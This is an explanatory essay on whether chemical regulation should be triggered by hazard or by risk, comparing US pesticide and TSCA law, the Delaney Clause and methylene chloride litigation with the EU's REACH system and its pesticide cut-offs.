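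The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 sets a stricter test for food, allowing a pesticide residue only if there is a reasonable certainty that it will do no harm. For cancer-causing substances without a safe dose, the EPA has generally taken this to mean a lifetime risk of no more than about one in a million. The EPA no longer weighs benefits to farmers, but it may keep an existing limit for such a substance at a somewhat higher risk if losing the pesticide would endanger health in other ways or seriously disrupt the food supply.

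A farmworker can therefore have less protection than a consumer. Suppose people who spray a product take in a fiftieth of the dose that left animals unharmed, when the usual limit is a hundredth. The EPA could still register the product if farmers would lose much of their crop without it. If consumers took in the same amount through food, the agency would have to refuse, however valuable the product was.

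The 1996 act also adds a tenfold margin of safety for infants and children. Its purpose is to allow for effects before and after birth and for gaps in the evidence. In the worked example, the highest dose without effect in animals was 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day:

10 mg/kg per day ÷ 100 ÷ 10 = 0.01 mg/kg per day

Nobody in that example took in more than a tenth of the original 0.1-milligram limit, so the substance would only just pass. The EPA may use a smaller extra factor, or none, if reliable data show that children would still be safe, and it often does.

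Assessors must also add up exposure from food, drinking water and use around the home. A toddler weighing 12 kilograms would have a daily limit of 0.12 milligrams. If the child took in 0.05 milligrams from food, 0.03 from water and 0.06 from a treated lawn, the total of 0.14 would exceed the limit even though no single source did. Where several pesticides harm the body in the same way, assessors must also consider their combined effect. This requirement partly addresses ChemSec's complaint that regulators look at chemicals one at a time, though it excludes what workers absorb on the job.

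### Industrial chemicals and unreasonable risk

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 covers most industrial chemicals. For its first forty years, it did little to remove dangerous chemicals from the market. The EPA banned asbestos in 1989, but a federal appeals court overturned the ban in 1991. Rothschild (2024) writes in the *Harvard Environmental Law Review* that people long considered the act a dead letter as a result. The original act required the EPA to choose the least burdensome measure that gave adequate protection, but Congress removed that requirement when it rewrote the law in 2016.

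Under the amended act, the EPA must first sort chemicals into high and low priority, based on their potential hazard and exposure. It then has about three years to evaluate the risks of each high-priority chemical under its "conditions of use", meaning the ways people are known, intended or reasonably expected to make, use and dispose of it. Next, it must decide, "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors", whether the chemical presents an unreasonable risk. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, quoted that statutory language in an earlier case about the solvent methylene chloride.

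If the EPA finds an unreasonable risk, it has a year to propose a rule and normally another year to complete it. The rule can range from a warning label to a ban, but it must be strict enough that the chemical no longer presents an unreasonable risk. The agency considers costs at this point, when it chooses between measures. The TSCA test is closer to a pure risk trigger than the pesticide test, because under TSCA a product's economic value cannot make its risk reasonable.

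Keller and Heckman's *More Musings on Unreasonable Risk* points out that neither Congress nor the EPA has defined "unreasonable risk", although the agency wrote procedures for risk evaluation in 2017 and again in 2024. Scientists can estimate how many people a solvent will injure, but deciding how many injuries are too many is a political judgment, even though supporters of risk assessment often present it as the scientific alternative to a political ban.

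The act also makes a small exception to its risk-based approach. For certain persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic chemicals that the EPA had already listed, Congress told the agency to reduce exposure as far as practicable without a full risk evaluation. Congress thought it unwise to wait for one when the chemicals build up in the environment. The EU bars pesticides with the same three properties.

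### One finding for each chemical or for each use

Many industrial chemicals have dozens of uses, and the EPA has changed its policy on whether to judge each use separately. Under its 2017 procedures, it made a finding for each use. In June 2021, after a change of government, the EPA said it would make a single finding for the whole chemical when this was clearly warranted for most of the chemical's uses, and it began revising its earlier findings in 2022. Speciality Chemicals Magazine's *Hazard* (2023) called this a move towards hazard-based regulation, because a single finding would not distinguish dangerous uses from those with negligible risk.

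Beck, then working for a law firm, had made the same charge in the 2021 column and also saw a problem with the word "most". If 49% of a chemical's uses were safe, would the whole chemical count as dangerous? And if only a few uses were dangerous, but those few could cause very severe harm, would the whole chemical count as safe?

The EPA still planned to estimate exposure for every use, so the comparison with hazard triggers goes too far. But critics were right that a single finding could make it easier to restrict a safe use. The agency had said it could regulate activities that did not themselves cause the unreasonable risk, for instance by limiting the processing of a chemical to control its use further along the supply chain.

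Some states thought the separate findings were the mistake. State attorneys general (2023) told the EPA that it had improperly judged each use of 1,4-dioxane, another solvent, on its own. One reason to prefer a single finding is that people may be exposed to a chemical in several ways at once. If a worker gets 40% of the safe limit from each of three uses, every use passes but the worker's total exposure is 20% over the limit. Pesticide law requires the EPA to add up such exposures in food, water and the home, but TSCA requires it only to explain whether it considered the combined exposure.

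The dispute reached the courts over methylene chloride, used in paint strippers and many other products. *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that the EPA's 2020 evaluation covered 53 uses and found an unreasonable risk to health in 47 of them. The agency later replaced these findings with a single finding for the whole chemical. In 2024 it banned 40 uses and imposed strict controls on the other 13, so the rule also covered the six uses the agency had cleared in 2020.

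Companies and trade associations challenged the rule, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported them in a brief arguing that the whole-chemical approach overstated the risk. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Mull Impact of EPA’s Worker Safety Issue in Solvent Rule* (2025) described the case as the first challenge to a rule of this kind under the 2016 amendments. By then the administration had changed again, and the EPA declined to defend some of the disputed policies. In September 2025 the agency proposed returning to separate findings.

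On 15 September 2026 the Fifth Circuit, which had also overturned the asbestos ban, struck down the methylene chloride rule and the finding behind it. The court held that TSCA requires the EPA to evaluate each condition of use and to regulate only as far as necessary to remove the unreasonable risk (Jones 2026, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*). The 2024 bans and exposure limits no longer apply, and the EPA must reconsider the matter. Other appeals courts could read the act differently, but the Fifth Circuit's reasoning would also apply to a single finding for any other chemical.

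The court also rejected the EPA's assumption that workers do not wear protective equipment, because it found no substantial evidence for the assumption and thought it conflicted with workplace safety rules and the agency's own past practice. Those rules allow an average of 25 parts per million of methylene chloride over an eight-hour day, while the EPA had set a limit of 2. PAN UK's hierarchy of control ranks masks and gloves as the last line of defence, but after this ruling a US regulator needs good evidence before it assumes that they will not protect workers.

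Hitchcock (2026), writing for the campaign group Toxic-Free Future in *Court’s methylene chloride decision leaves public health in danger*, objects that the decision exposes workers and consumers to a chemical linked to cancer, brain damage and death. The court found that the EPA had not justified these particular restrictions, not that methylene chloride is safe. Bergeson (2026), in *The East Fork Decision*, notes that TSCA sets a more demanding standard of evidence for the agency than ordinary US administrative law does. Gaps in the evidence on any one use therefore favour the manufacturer.

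### The Delaney Clause

The United States has also tried a pure hazard trigger. In 1958 Congress required manufacturers to show that new food additives were safe. James Delaney, a congressman from New York, secured a clause that barred regulators from approving any additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. The Delaney Clause makes no exception for tiny doses, negligible exposure or useful products. Congress passed a similar clause for colour additives in 1960.

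The Delaney Clause also applied to some pesticides. Officials could weigh risks and benefits when they set a limit for residues on raw crops, but processing can concentrate a residue. If a pesticide was legal at 1 part per million on fresh grapes and reached 3 parts per million in raisins, the residue in the raisins counted as a food additive, and the clause barred it if the pesticide caused cancer in animals. The same chemical could therefore be legal in one food and illegal in another, for reasons that had little to do with how much of it people ate.

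The problem grew worse as instruments improved. In the 1950s chemists typically measured residues in parts per million, but by the 1980s they could often detect parts per billion or less. A food that had seemed free of a carcinogen could now contain a measurable trace, even though nobody was eating more of the carcinogen. Regulators tried to ignore risks that were too small to matter, but the courts stopped them. In 1987 a federal appeals court refused to let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a dye with an estimated lifetime cancer risk of one in 19 billion. At that level, if every American had used the dye, there would have been only about a one-in-eighty chance of a single extra cancer case.

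The EPA adopted a similar policy for pesticides in 1988, treating a lifetime cancer risk of about one in a million as negligible. It used this policy to keep residue limits for four pesticides, including mancozeb, the fungicide whose approval the EU refused to renew in 2020. In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), another appeals court held that the clause made no exception for negligible risks. The ruling threatened dozens of other pesticides, including some that were less dangerous than older products that the clause did not cover.

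Congress responded in 1996 by removing pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause and putting raw and processed foods under the same "reasonable certainty" test. Manufacturers no longer faced an absolute ban on carcinogens, but they had to meet the new requirements on children and combined exposure, which cover many kinds of harm besides cancer. For a pesticide that damages the nervous system, the new risk trigger was stricter than the earlier law.

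The clause still applies to food and colour additives. In January 2025 the FDA revoked its approval of Red No. 3, a dye used in sweets, cakes and some medicines, because high doses had caused thyroid tumours in male rats. The agency said the dye caused these tumours through a hormonal mechanism specific to rats, and that the evidence did not show a danger to people at ordinary intakes, but the law required it to act anyway. Food companies have until 15 January 2027 to stop using the dye, and drug companies have another year.

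Experts applying the EU's hazard criteria would have treated this evidence differently, because they do not classify a substance as a carcinogen if they can show that the mechanism is irrelevant to humans. When the FDA acted, the EU still allowed the dye in cocktail cherries. So Red No. 3 is good evidence against an absolute hazard trigger, but weaker evidence against the EU's cut-offs, which give regulators more ways to avoid such a result. The ban also did consumers little harm, because the dye only makes food look redder, whereas losing a pesticide that protects a crop would be more serious.

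### Whether exposure estimates can be trusted

A risk trigger is only as reliable as the risk estimate it uses. Companies supply much of the evidence on how people use their products, and they have an interest in showing that exposure is low. They may also leave out unrecommended uses. ChemSec complains that EU risk assessments do not require companies to consider everyday mistakes, such as leaving a non-stick pan on a hot stove.

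The later history of Löfstedt's two chemicals supports this concern. In 2010 EFSA saw no need to lower its limit for bisphenol A, but a few years later it began the drastic cuts described earlier. In 2005 the European Commission exempted deca-BDE from a ban on flame retardants in electronics, after a risk assessment found no need for further measures to protect consumers. The EU's Court of Justice overturned the exemption in 2008, and in 2017 the countries in the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on persistent pollutants, agreed to eliminate deca-BDE, with some exceptions. These are only two cases, and Löfstedt chose them because they were controversial. For bisphenol A, the main error was also in the safe level, not the estimate of exposure.

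Defenders of risk assessment can reply that hazard triggers also depend on company data. A pesticide manufacturer pays for most of the animal studies that determine whether its product counts as a carcinogen. If regulators cannot trust a company's exposure figures, they have reason to doubt its toxicology too. Exposure is in some ways easier to check, because governments can test food, water and human blood after a product goes on sale. The US Department of Agriculture has tested food for pesticide residues every year since 1991.

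Assessors can also allow for uncertainty by assuming the worst. The EPA often starts by assuming that farmers treat the whole crop and that all of it carries the highest legal residue. If the estimated exposure is still safe, the EPA does not need more accurate figures, which would only lower the estimate. If it is not safe, the company has a reason to provide better data. The extra margin for children works similarly, because the EPA can reduce it only when it has reliable evidence.

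These replies are convincing for residues in food, which laboratories can measure and which reach people by a route that regulators understand well. They are less convincing for workers, whose exposure can depend on whether someone wears a mask or cleans a machine with compressed air. Estimates of their exposure therefore rest on assumptions about behaviour, and the result may depend on who makes the final decision. Chakraborty describes campaigners' challenge to the way British regulators modelled the exposure of people near sprayed fields. The case took three years and cost taxpayers £2 million, and the appeal court left the choice of model to the regulator. The Fifth Circuit did not give the EPA the same freedom over methylene chloride. Cautious assumptions can protect people when exposure estimates are uncertain, but only if the law allows regulators to make them.

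## The case for combining both, and how REACH does it

Some toxicologists and lawyers think regulators don't have to choose between hazard and risk. A regulator has to identify a hazard before estimating a risk, and most of the laws described so far use both. The EU's pesticide cut-offs have exceptions that depend on exposure, and the US law on industrial chemicals requires action on certain persistent pollutants without a full risk evaluation. On this third view, hazard and risk are stages of one process, and lawmakers need to decide what each stage should trigger. For instance, a hazard classification might be enough to require a label, while a ban on every use might also require an estimate of exposure. REACH, the EU's main law on industrial chemicals, combines the two in this way.

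### A dispute about acceptable risk

Leonelli (2022), in *Transatlantic Divergencies in the Regulation of Uncertain Risks*, disputes the common description of the EU as hazard-based and the United States as risk-based. On Leonelli's reading of the pesticide cut-offs, EU lawmakers presumed that the most hazardous substances pose too great a risk at any level of exposure, but let companies rebut that presumption. In Leonelli's view, the two systems differ in how much risk they accept and how they treat uncertainty. US law weighs a pesticide's harm against its economic benefits, and the EPA tends to discount dangers that scientists have not firmly established. The EU aims for more protection than a cost-benefit comparison would justify, and it may act on incomplete evidence.

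The limits on pesticide residues in food support this account, because the EU and the US both set them by assessing risk. Leonelli, using figures from a PAN UK report, cites US limits that are 2 to 1,000 times as high as the EU's. A risk-based rule can therefore be very strict. The EU sets each limit at the lowest level that still lets the pesticide work under good farming practice, even if the acceptable daily intake would allow more.

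But companies cannot rebut the cut-offs for mutagens and persistent pollutants, which have no exceptions. A presumption that nobody may contest has the same effect on a product as a hazard-based ban. Leonelli explains why lawmakers might want such a rule, but lawmakers still have to decide when officials should consider exposure.

### Grading hazards

In *The codification of hazard and its impact on the hazard versus risk controversy*, Doe, Boobis and colleagues (2021) blame the dispute on all-or-nothing classification. The ten authors include an employee of Syngenta, a pesticide manufacturer. They distinguish three levels of "codification", meaning ways to condense thousands of test results into a form regulators can use.

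| Level | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether a substance can cause a type of harm | EU classification of carcinogens |
| 2 | Which of several bands it belongs to, by severity or potency | Skin irritation |
| 3 | Where it lies on a continuous scale | Acceptable daily intake |

Doe and colleagues place the EU's categories for carcinogens, mutagens and reproductive toxicants at level 1 because the categories rank only the strength of the evidence. The dose needed to cause tumours in animals varies by a factor of up to a billion between carcinogens, and the range for reproductive toxicants is about a million. Doe and colleagues think treating such different substances alike is scientifically justified only if no dose of any of them is harmless. They accept that treating them alike was a reasonable precaution when toxicologists knew little about how chemicals cause cancer,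 but argue that it now leads each side to collect evidence for the classification it wants, as in a lawsuit.

EU guidance already contains a level 2 scale. It grades carcinogens by the daily dose that causes tumours in a quarter of the test animals, and reproductive toxicants by the dose that increases an effect by 10%. The doses below are in milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day.

| Potency | Carcinogens | Reproductive toxicants |
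|---|---|---|
| High | Below 1 | 4 or less |
| Medium | 1 to 100 | Between 4 and 400 |
| Low | Above 100 | 400 or more |

Assessors can then move a substance to a higher or lower band based on other evidence, such as how it causes the harm. Authorities currently use these bands only to set how much of a substance a mixture can contain before the mixture counts as hazardous. For a known or presumed reproductive toxicant, the limit is normally 0.3%, but it falls to 0.03% for high potency and rises to 3% for low potency. Doe and colleagues would use the bands to classify the substances themselves.

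The substance in the earlier worked example caused malformations at doses well above 10 milligrams. Its potency would be medium if the 10% dose were 50 milligrams and low if it were 500. If lawmakers barred only high-potency substances and sent the rest to a risk assessment, the substance would escape an automatic ban in either case. That rule would still be a hazard trigger, because officials could apply it without estimating anyone's exposure. It could keep some safe uses legal without giving up much of the speed that supporters of hazard-based bans want.

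Doe and colleagues also expect more categories to mean fewer disputes. Whether they do depends on what each category triggers. If the rules become slightly stricter from one band to the next, a company gains little by moving its product down a band. But if high potency means a ban and medium potency does not, companies will dispute whether the critical dose is 3.9 or 4.1 milligrams. The bands also rely on the same kind of dose data as safe levels, so a revision as large as the one EFSA made for bisphenol A would move a substance from the low band to the high one.

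### What triggers each step of REACH

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006) created REACH, which stands for registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals. REACH came into force in 2007, and its main steps have different triggers.

| Step | Trigger | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | 1 tonne a year per company | The company submits safety data |
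| Chemical safety report | 10 tonnes a year per company | The company assesses the hazards |
| Exposure assessment | A hazard found in that report | The company shows that each use is safe |
| Candidate List | A hazard of very high concern | Suppliers inform their customers |
| Authorisation | Selection from the Candidate List | Users need permission after a set date |
| Restriction under Article 68(1) | Unacceptable risk | The EU limits or bans uses |
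| Restriction under Article 68(2) | A CMR substance that consumers could use | The EU limits or bans consumer uses |

Registration depends on tonnage, and the data requirements increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. Tonnage is easy to measure, but it is only a rough guide to exposure and does not indicate hazard. Because the law counts each company's tonnage separately, ten importers that each bring in 0.9 tonnes of a chemical do not have to register it, even though 9 tonnes reach the market.

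Registration is also much less demanding than pesticide approval. *The Need for Speed*, a 2022 report by Santos, Buonsante and colleagues for the European Environmental Bureau (EEB), a network of environmental groups, points out that ECHA initially checks whether a registration is complete, not whether the data are any good. Companies can start selling within about three weeks.

In the chemical safety report, the company first looks for hazards. If the substance belongs to one of the specified hazard classes, or meets the PBT or vPvB criteria for persistent pollutants, the company must also estimate exposure throughout the substance's life cycle. It then compares human exposure with the derived no-effect level, the exposure that people should not exceed, and concentrations in the environment with a similar limit.

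Suppose a company sells 50 tonnes a year of the substance in the worked example as an industrial solvent. The derived no-effect level is 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day, and workers take in 0.01 milligrams:

0.01 mg/kg per day ÷ 0.1 mg/kg per day = 0.1

The risk counts as adequately controlled if this ratio is no higher than 1. If it were 3, the company would have to improve its safeguards, for instance with better ventilation, or advise customers against the use. Here the hazard classification triggers a risk assessment, as the third position recommends. The weakness is that the company does the assessment itself.

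### Substances of very high concern

ECHA keeps a Candidate List of substances of very high concern, which includes CMR substances in categories 1A and 1B and substances that meet the PBT or vPvB criteria. The authorities can add others, such as endocrine disruptors, if the evidence shows that they cause an equivalent level of concern. If one of these substances makes up more than 0.1% of an article's weight, the supplier must tell business customers and any consumer who asks that it is present, even if no one has shown that the article is dangerous to use.

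ECHA then recommends some of the listed substances for the authorisation list. It gives priority to those with PBT or vPvB properties, widely dispersed uses or high volumes, so likely exposure affects its choice. When the EU adds a substance to that list, it sets a "sunset date", after which companies need permission to use the substance.

Under REACH, companies can get permission in two ways. The Commission must grant it if the company shows adequate control of the risk, using the same ratio as in the safety report. The solvent, with a ratio of 0.1, would qualify. This route is not available for PBT and vPvB substances or for CMR substances without a safe threshold. For these, the Commission may still grant permission if the social and economic benefits outweigh the risk and there is no suitable alternative. Leonelli's idea of a rebuttable presumption fits this system better than it fits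 the pesticide cut-offs, since a company can apply for permission whatever the hazard.

However, authorisation has a large gap. According to a comparison of the REACH procedures by ESCIES, an information service for the European space industry, authorisation covers using a substance or putting it into an article, but not manufacturing it. Authorisation also doesn't cover imported articles, so a European furniture maker might need permission to treat a chair with a listed substance, while a competitor could treat an identical chair abroad and import it without permission.

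### Two kinds of restriction

Restrictions can close this gap because they can cover imported goods. Under Article 68(1), a member state, or ECHA if the Commission asks it to, prepares a dossier to show that a substance poses an unacceptable risk. One ECHA committee examines the risk and another the costs and benefits. The Commission then drafts a restriction, and member states vote on it. According to ESCIES, a substance can be restricted without being registered or even classified as hazardous. But the authorities bear the burden of proof, which falls on companies under authorisation.

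Article 68(2) of REACH provides for the generic risk approach. If consumers could use a substance classified as carcinogenic, mutagenic or toxic for reproduction (CMR) in category 1A or 1B, the Commission can propose a restriction without a dossier on the risk of each use. ECHA's *Handling restriction proposals under REACH* (2023) confirms that the agency and its committees have no formal role in this procedure.

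REACH already bans sales to the public of most such substances, and of mixtures that contain more than the limits described above. The factory could get permission to use the solvent, but a shop could not sell the public a cleaning fluid containing 1% of it if the solvent's potency were medium. It could if the potency were low, so potency already affects one of the EU's hazard-based bans. Treating factories and households differently makes sense because an employer can train workers and monitor the air, but nobody supervises people cleaning their kitchens.

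### Essential use

The European Commission's *Chemicals Strategy for Sustainability* (2020) proposed extending the generic approach to endocrine disruptors and persistent, bioaccumulative substances in consumer products, and possibly to substances that harm the immune, nervous or respiratory system. The strategy would also give professional users, such as painters and cleaners, the same protection as consumers. Manufacturers could keep using the most harmful substances only where society needed them.

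This "essential use" test comes from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which let countries keep using some of them in asthma inhalers. Under criteria the Commission published in 2024, a use is essential if it has no acceptable alternative and is either necessary for health or safety or critical for the functioning of society. A water-repellent coating might pass on a surgeon's gown but would probably fail on a fashionable jacket, even if nothing else worked as well.

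The test is based on how much people need a product, not how much harm it does. A cosmetic with an exposure ratio of 0.1 could fail it, while a medical device with a higher ratio could pass. Supporters think this is fair for the most harmful substances, because even a small risk is hard to justify for a trivial benefit.

ChemSec thinks assessing each use specifically can lead to "paralysis by analysis", because the assessments need a lot of data and give companies many uncertainties to dispute. It would use the generic approach to choose which chemicals to regulate, though it accepts that specific assessments are sometimes very useful. *The revision of the REACH authorisation and restriction system*, from the German Environment Agency, also supports extending the generic approach, with exceptions for essential uses that have no alternative.

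The industry association Cefic opposes any extension. Cefic's *Action 4 Avoid overly simplistic assessment use targeted restrictions instead* (2025) argues that regulators need to understand how people use a chemical and how much of it reaches them. It also warns that inspectors struggle to enforce very broad bans, citing a proposed restriction on skin sensitisers in textiles that covers so many substances that laboratories would struggle to test for them. But France and Sweden proposed that restriction under the ordinary procedure in Article 68(1), so the problem comes from the number of substances covered, not from presuming exposure. Cefic's stronger point is that people's exposure to the same substance can differ greatly between products. Doe and colleagues quote a similar warning from scientists at the BfR, who thought the strategy would make the system "inherently arbitrary and inconsistent".

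### The abandoned revision

To extend Article 68(2), the EU would have to amend REACH. The Commission postponed its proposal several times. In May 2025, Commission Vice-President Stéphane Séjourné still promised "fewer individual authorisations and more global restrictions", according to Agence Europe's *Revision of REACH regulation will be guided by “speeding up procedures”* (2025). That September, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, rejected a first version, according to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026).

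On 27 April 2026 the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told a European Parliament committee that the Commission would not propose a full revision of REACH for now, because businesses and citizens needed certainty and predictability (CDX's *No REACH Revision for Now* (2026)). The Council of the EU's *REACH Regulation* (2026), a paper for environment ministers, adds that chemical companies face high energy costs and growing foreign competition, and that reopening the law would create prolonged uncertainty. It confirms that the Commission has dropped the revision for its current term, which runs until 2029.

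Industry groups welcomed the decision and environmental groups opposed it. The Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* (2026) cites a count by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, in which members of the Commission met industry 93 times and civil society 14 times. The count shows that industry had better access, but not that the meetings changed the outcome.

The Commission can still amend the annexes through comitology, in which it works with a committee of member states' representatives. The European Parliament and the Council can block many of these changes but cannot rewrite them. Restrictions are entries in an annex, so the Commission can continue to propose bans under the existing rules. The Council's paper also suggests requiring more data on newly recognised hazards. But the Commission cannot use the annexes to extend Article 68(2) to endocrine disruptors or to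 make essential use the general legal test for exceptions.

*Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* (Lorusso, 2026) describes a possible factor that would make the risk assessments stricter by accounting for people's exposure to many chemicals at once. If the factor were 5, a use with an exposure ratio of 0.3, which passes today, would have an adjusted ratio of 1.5 and fail. The solvent's ratio would rise from 0.1 to 0.5, so it would still pass. The Commission has not said whether it will propose the factor.

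### Whether the stages keep the speed of a hazard rule

REACH works fairly quickly when a hazard has an automatic consequence, and slowly when officials have to decide what to do about it. Santos and colleagues studied ECHA's files on 1,109 chemicals and found that it typically took about six months to put a substance on the Candidate List, but another five years to restrict it or nine to control it through authorisation. An official EU-wide classification took more than five years, so even an automatic ban may be delayed until someone establishes the hazard.

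Santos and colleagues add up every possible step and get a total of more than 19 years for a restriction. The usual wait is probably shorter, because authorities can skip some steps or do them at the same time. ESCIES gives minimum times of about four years for a restriction and six for an authorisation. Both sources find that authorisation, which starts from a list of hazards, takes longer than restriction, which usually requires evidence of risk. The comparison in ESCIES is not quite fair, because it counts authorisation up to the sunset date but restriction only up to the legal decision, after which companies often get extra time. Still, it gives no sign that starting from a hazard makes the whole process faster.

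Officials also often analyse what kind of regulation a substance needs before choosing a procedure, although the law does not require this case-by-case work. Santos and colleagues found that more than 300 of these analyses over 11 years had led to controls on only three chemicals. Some of the other cases may not have needed controls, and some were probably still in progress, but the analyses take some of the time that a hazard trigger is meant to save.

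Even restrictions under Article 68(2) have been delayed. The environmental law group ClientEarth calls the procedure the easiest and lightest, but also the least used. In April 2022 the European Commission included a restriction on CMR substances in childcare articles in its Restrictions Roadmap, a list of planned bans. In 2024 it was still planning a first committee discussion, for that October. Under the generic approach, the Commission does not have to estimate exposure for each product, but it still has to choose the products, draft the ban and persuade member states to support it.

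Much of the delay comes after the scientific work. Mirella Miettinen, who studies chemicals regulation at the University of Eastern Finland, said many restrictions on the roadmap had received their scientific opinions but were stuck at the decision stage (e-mc2.gr's *Largest-ever ban on toxic chemicals in EU hit by ‘extremely frustrating’ delays*). The EU had adopted 11 restrictions between the start of the roadmap and July 2026, and six more were in their final stages, according to the EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap* (2026). A simpler scientific test would not have sped up the cases that were waiting for a political decision.

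An essential-use test could bring back more individual assessments. ClientEarth argues in *A coherent approach to continuous use of the most harmful substances* (2023) that the existing exceptions under REACH are too lenient and take too much work, partly because the authorities know little about how companies use the substances. Suppose a generic ban covered 1,000 uses and companies requested exceptions for 100. Officials would examine 100 cases instead of 1,000, but each would require a difficult judgement about social need and alternatives. Safety would also depend on what companies could do while they waited. Under the authorisation rules, a company that applies in time can keep using the substance until the Commission decides, so it benefits from a slow decision.

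## Whether a hazard trigger saves time and work

Supporters of hazard triggers expect them to be quicker and cheaper than risk assessments. Critics think the savings are illusory because officials end up assessing the risks anyway, as they did with mancozeb. A trigger may also save work without saving time, if it spares officials an assessment but doesn't take the product off the market any sooner.

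The best evidence on pesticides is the European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EC) No 1107/2009* (2020), which runs from June 2011, when the regulation took effect, to the end of 2018. The Commission combined its own records with surveys of national authorities and interest groups, 60 interviews and a public consultation that drew 9,847 replies. The evaluation came early, when officials had completed only 68 renewals under the new rules. The Commission also helps run the system it was evaluating, although many of its findings on the cut-offs were critical.

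### Refusals and missing applications

Between 2011 and 2018 the EU refused, declined to renew or withdrew approval for 22 active substances because of health or environmental concerns. (The Commission's footnote lists 23 names.) Only three, the weedkiller linuron and the fungicides iprodione and propiconazole, lost their approval because of a hazard cut-off. That leaves 19 decisions based on the ordinary assessment.

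The three substances that met a cut-off also failed the ordinary assessment. The problems included excessive exposure of the people applying them, a high risk to birds and wild mammals, and gaps in the evidence on groundwater and food. The cut-offs therefore made no difference to the outcome in these cases, which weakens both the claim that the cut-offs give extra protection and the complaint that they remove safe products.

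The cut-offs had more effect on whether companies applied. The Commission looked at two rounds of renewals and identified the substances it thought would or might meet a cut-off.

| Renewal round | Substances identified | No renewal sought | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Fourth | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| Total | 21 | 13 | 8 |

National authorities had nothing to evaluate for the 13 substances without an application. For the other eight, they did as much work as for an ordinary pesticide, and sometimes more.

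### Why officials kept assessing risk

The regulation was supposed to let assessors stop early when they found one of the main cut-off properties. The European Commission's accompanying report to the European Parliament gives two main reasons why member states continued their assessments anyway.

The exceptions were one source of work, because officials had to estimate exposure whenever a company claimed that it was negligible. The Commission had not finished its guidance on such claims by October 2018, more than seven years after the regulation took effect. EFSA's methods for judging whether farmers needed a substance to control a serious danger came out in July 2016 for weedkillers, April 2017 for insecticides and December 2017 for fungicides.

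The other reason was late classification. Many substances had no official EU-wide classification when their review began, and member states did not always propose one early on. The weedkiller bromoxynil, for example, had no classification that met a cut-off when the company applied, and the member state in charge did not suggest one. After other experts had reviewed the evidence, EFSA decided that category 1B for reproductive toxicity would be more appropriate. The company then had to be given a chance to argue for an exception, officials had to assess its new evidence, and EFSA had to organise another expert review before publishing its conclusion.

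An authority that stopped at the cut-off also risked having to go back and do the rest of the assessment if ECHA's experts later disagreed about the classification. Completing everything the first time avoided that risk, even if much of the work proved unnecessary.

The European Commission concluded that the cut-offs had added to the work and the delays, but they were not the main cause of the delays. Member states delivered only about 10% of their draft reports on time and blamed poor dossiers, new testing requirements and a shortage of experts. As of October 2018, the EU had not renewed any substance before its original ten-year approval ran out.

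While a review is under way, the EU usually extends the old approval, so a slow hazard decision leaves the hazardous product on sale. The Commission acknowledged that, for this reason, delays over the exceptions may have left people's health unprotected. The campaign group PAN Europe complained in its response to the evaluation, *REFIT of the Pesticide (EC 1107/2009) and Maximum Residue Limits in food*, that the EU was only starting to ban the most hazardous pesticides nine years after the regulation came into force. The group supports the hazard criteria and blamed the extensions and exceptions for the delay.

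In January 2020 the Commission changed the renewal rules so that member states must propose a classification early in the process. It also recommended that they continue a full assessment only if the substance passes the cut-offs or the company asks for an exception. But a company with a valuable product has a strong reason to ask for one, so the change saves the most work on substances that companies were least likely to defend.

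### The deterrent effect

Companies have good reason not to apply if they expect to fail. The Commission estimated that the industry spends up to €196 million a year on about 48 renewals, or roughly €4 million each. A company that thought its substance had a one-in-ten chance of renewal would need to expect more than €40 million in profit from success to justify applying.

Deterrence depends on companies being able to predict the result. The substances that companies abandoned in the third round already had a classification that pointed to a cut-off, whether official, proposed or reported by companies themselves. Bromoxynil had no such classification, and its manufacturer applied. A hazard trigger therefore saves the most work when someone has already established the hazard, which can itself take years.

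The work saved on the 13 missing applications could outweigh the extra work on the other eight substances. Suppose each of the eight took 50% more work than an ordinary review, the equivalent of 12 ordinary reviews in total. Without the cut-offs, the eight would have taken eight reviews' worth of work, and each missing application that the company would otherwise have submitted would have added one more. The cut-offs would save work overall if they had deterred at least five applications.

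It is hard to know whether the cut-offs discouraged applications, because companies also abandon old pesticides when sales are falling or when they expect them to fail the ordinary assessment. Companies had stopped supporting 13 of the 21 substances that faced a cut-off. Across the whole market, they had stopped supporting 60 substances whose approvals were due to expire by the end of 2022, or about one in eight of the 484 approved in 2018. The comparison is rough, because many of the 484 had not yet come up for renewal, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the cut-offs did discourage applications.

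The savings in time were smaller. A company that doesn't apply can normally keep selling its product until the existing approval expires. For the seven substances abandoned in the fourth round, approval could last until the end of 2021, more than ten years after the cut-offs took effect.

### Asbestos in the United States

Defenders of hazard triggers usually answer complaints about the EU's delays by arguing that risk triggers can be much slower, and their standard example is asbestos. The EPA announced in 1979 that it was considering an asbestos rule under TSCA, the US law on industrial chemicals, and banned most asbestos products ten years later. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit overturned most of the ban. The judges held that the agency lacked substantial evidence for the ban and had not properly considered less burdensome measures, as the original act required.

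The EPA did not complete another ban until March 2024, eight years after Congress removed the least-burdensome requirement. The new rule covers chrysotile, or white asbestos, the only type that American companies still imported. The EPA found that chrysotile causes lung cancer, mesothelioma and cancers of the larynx and ovary. Even so, the rule gives some chlorine manufacturers up to twelve years to convert their plants.

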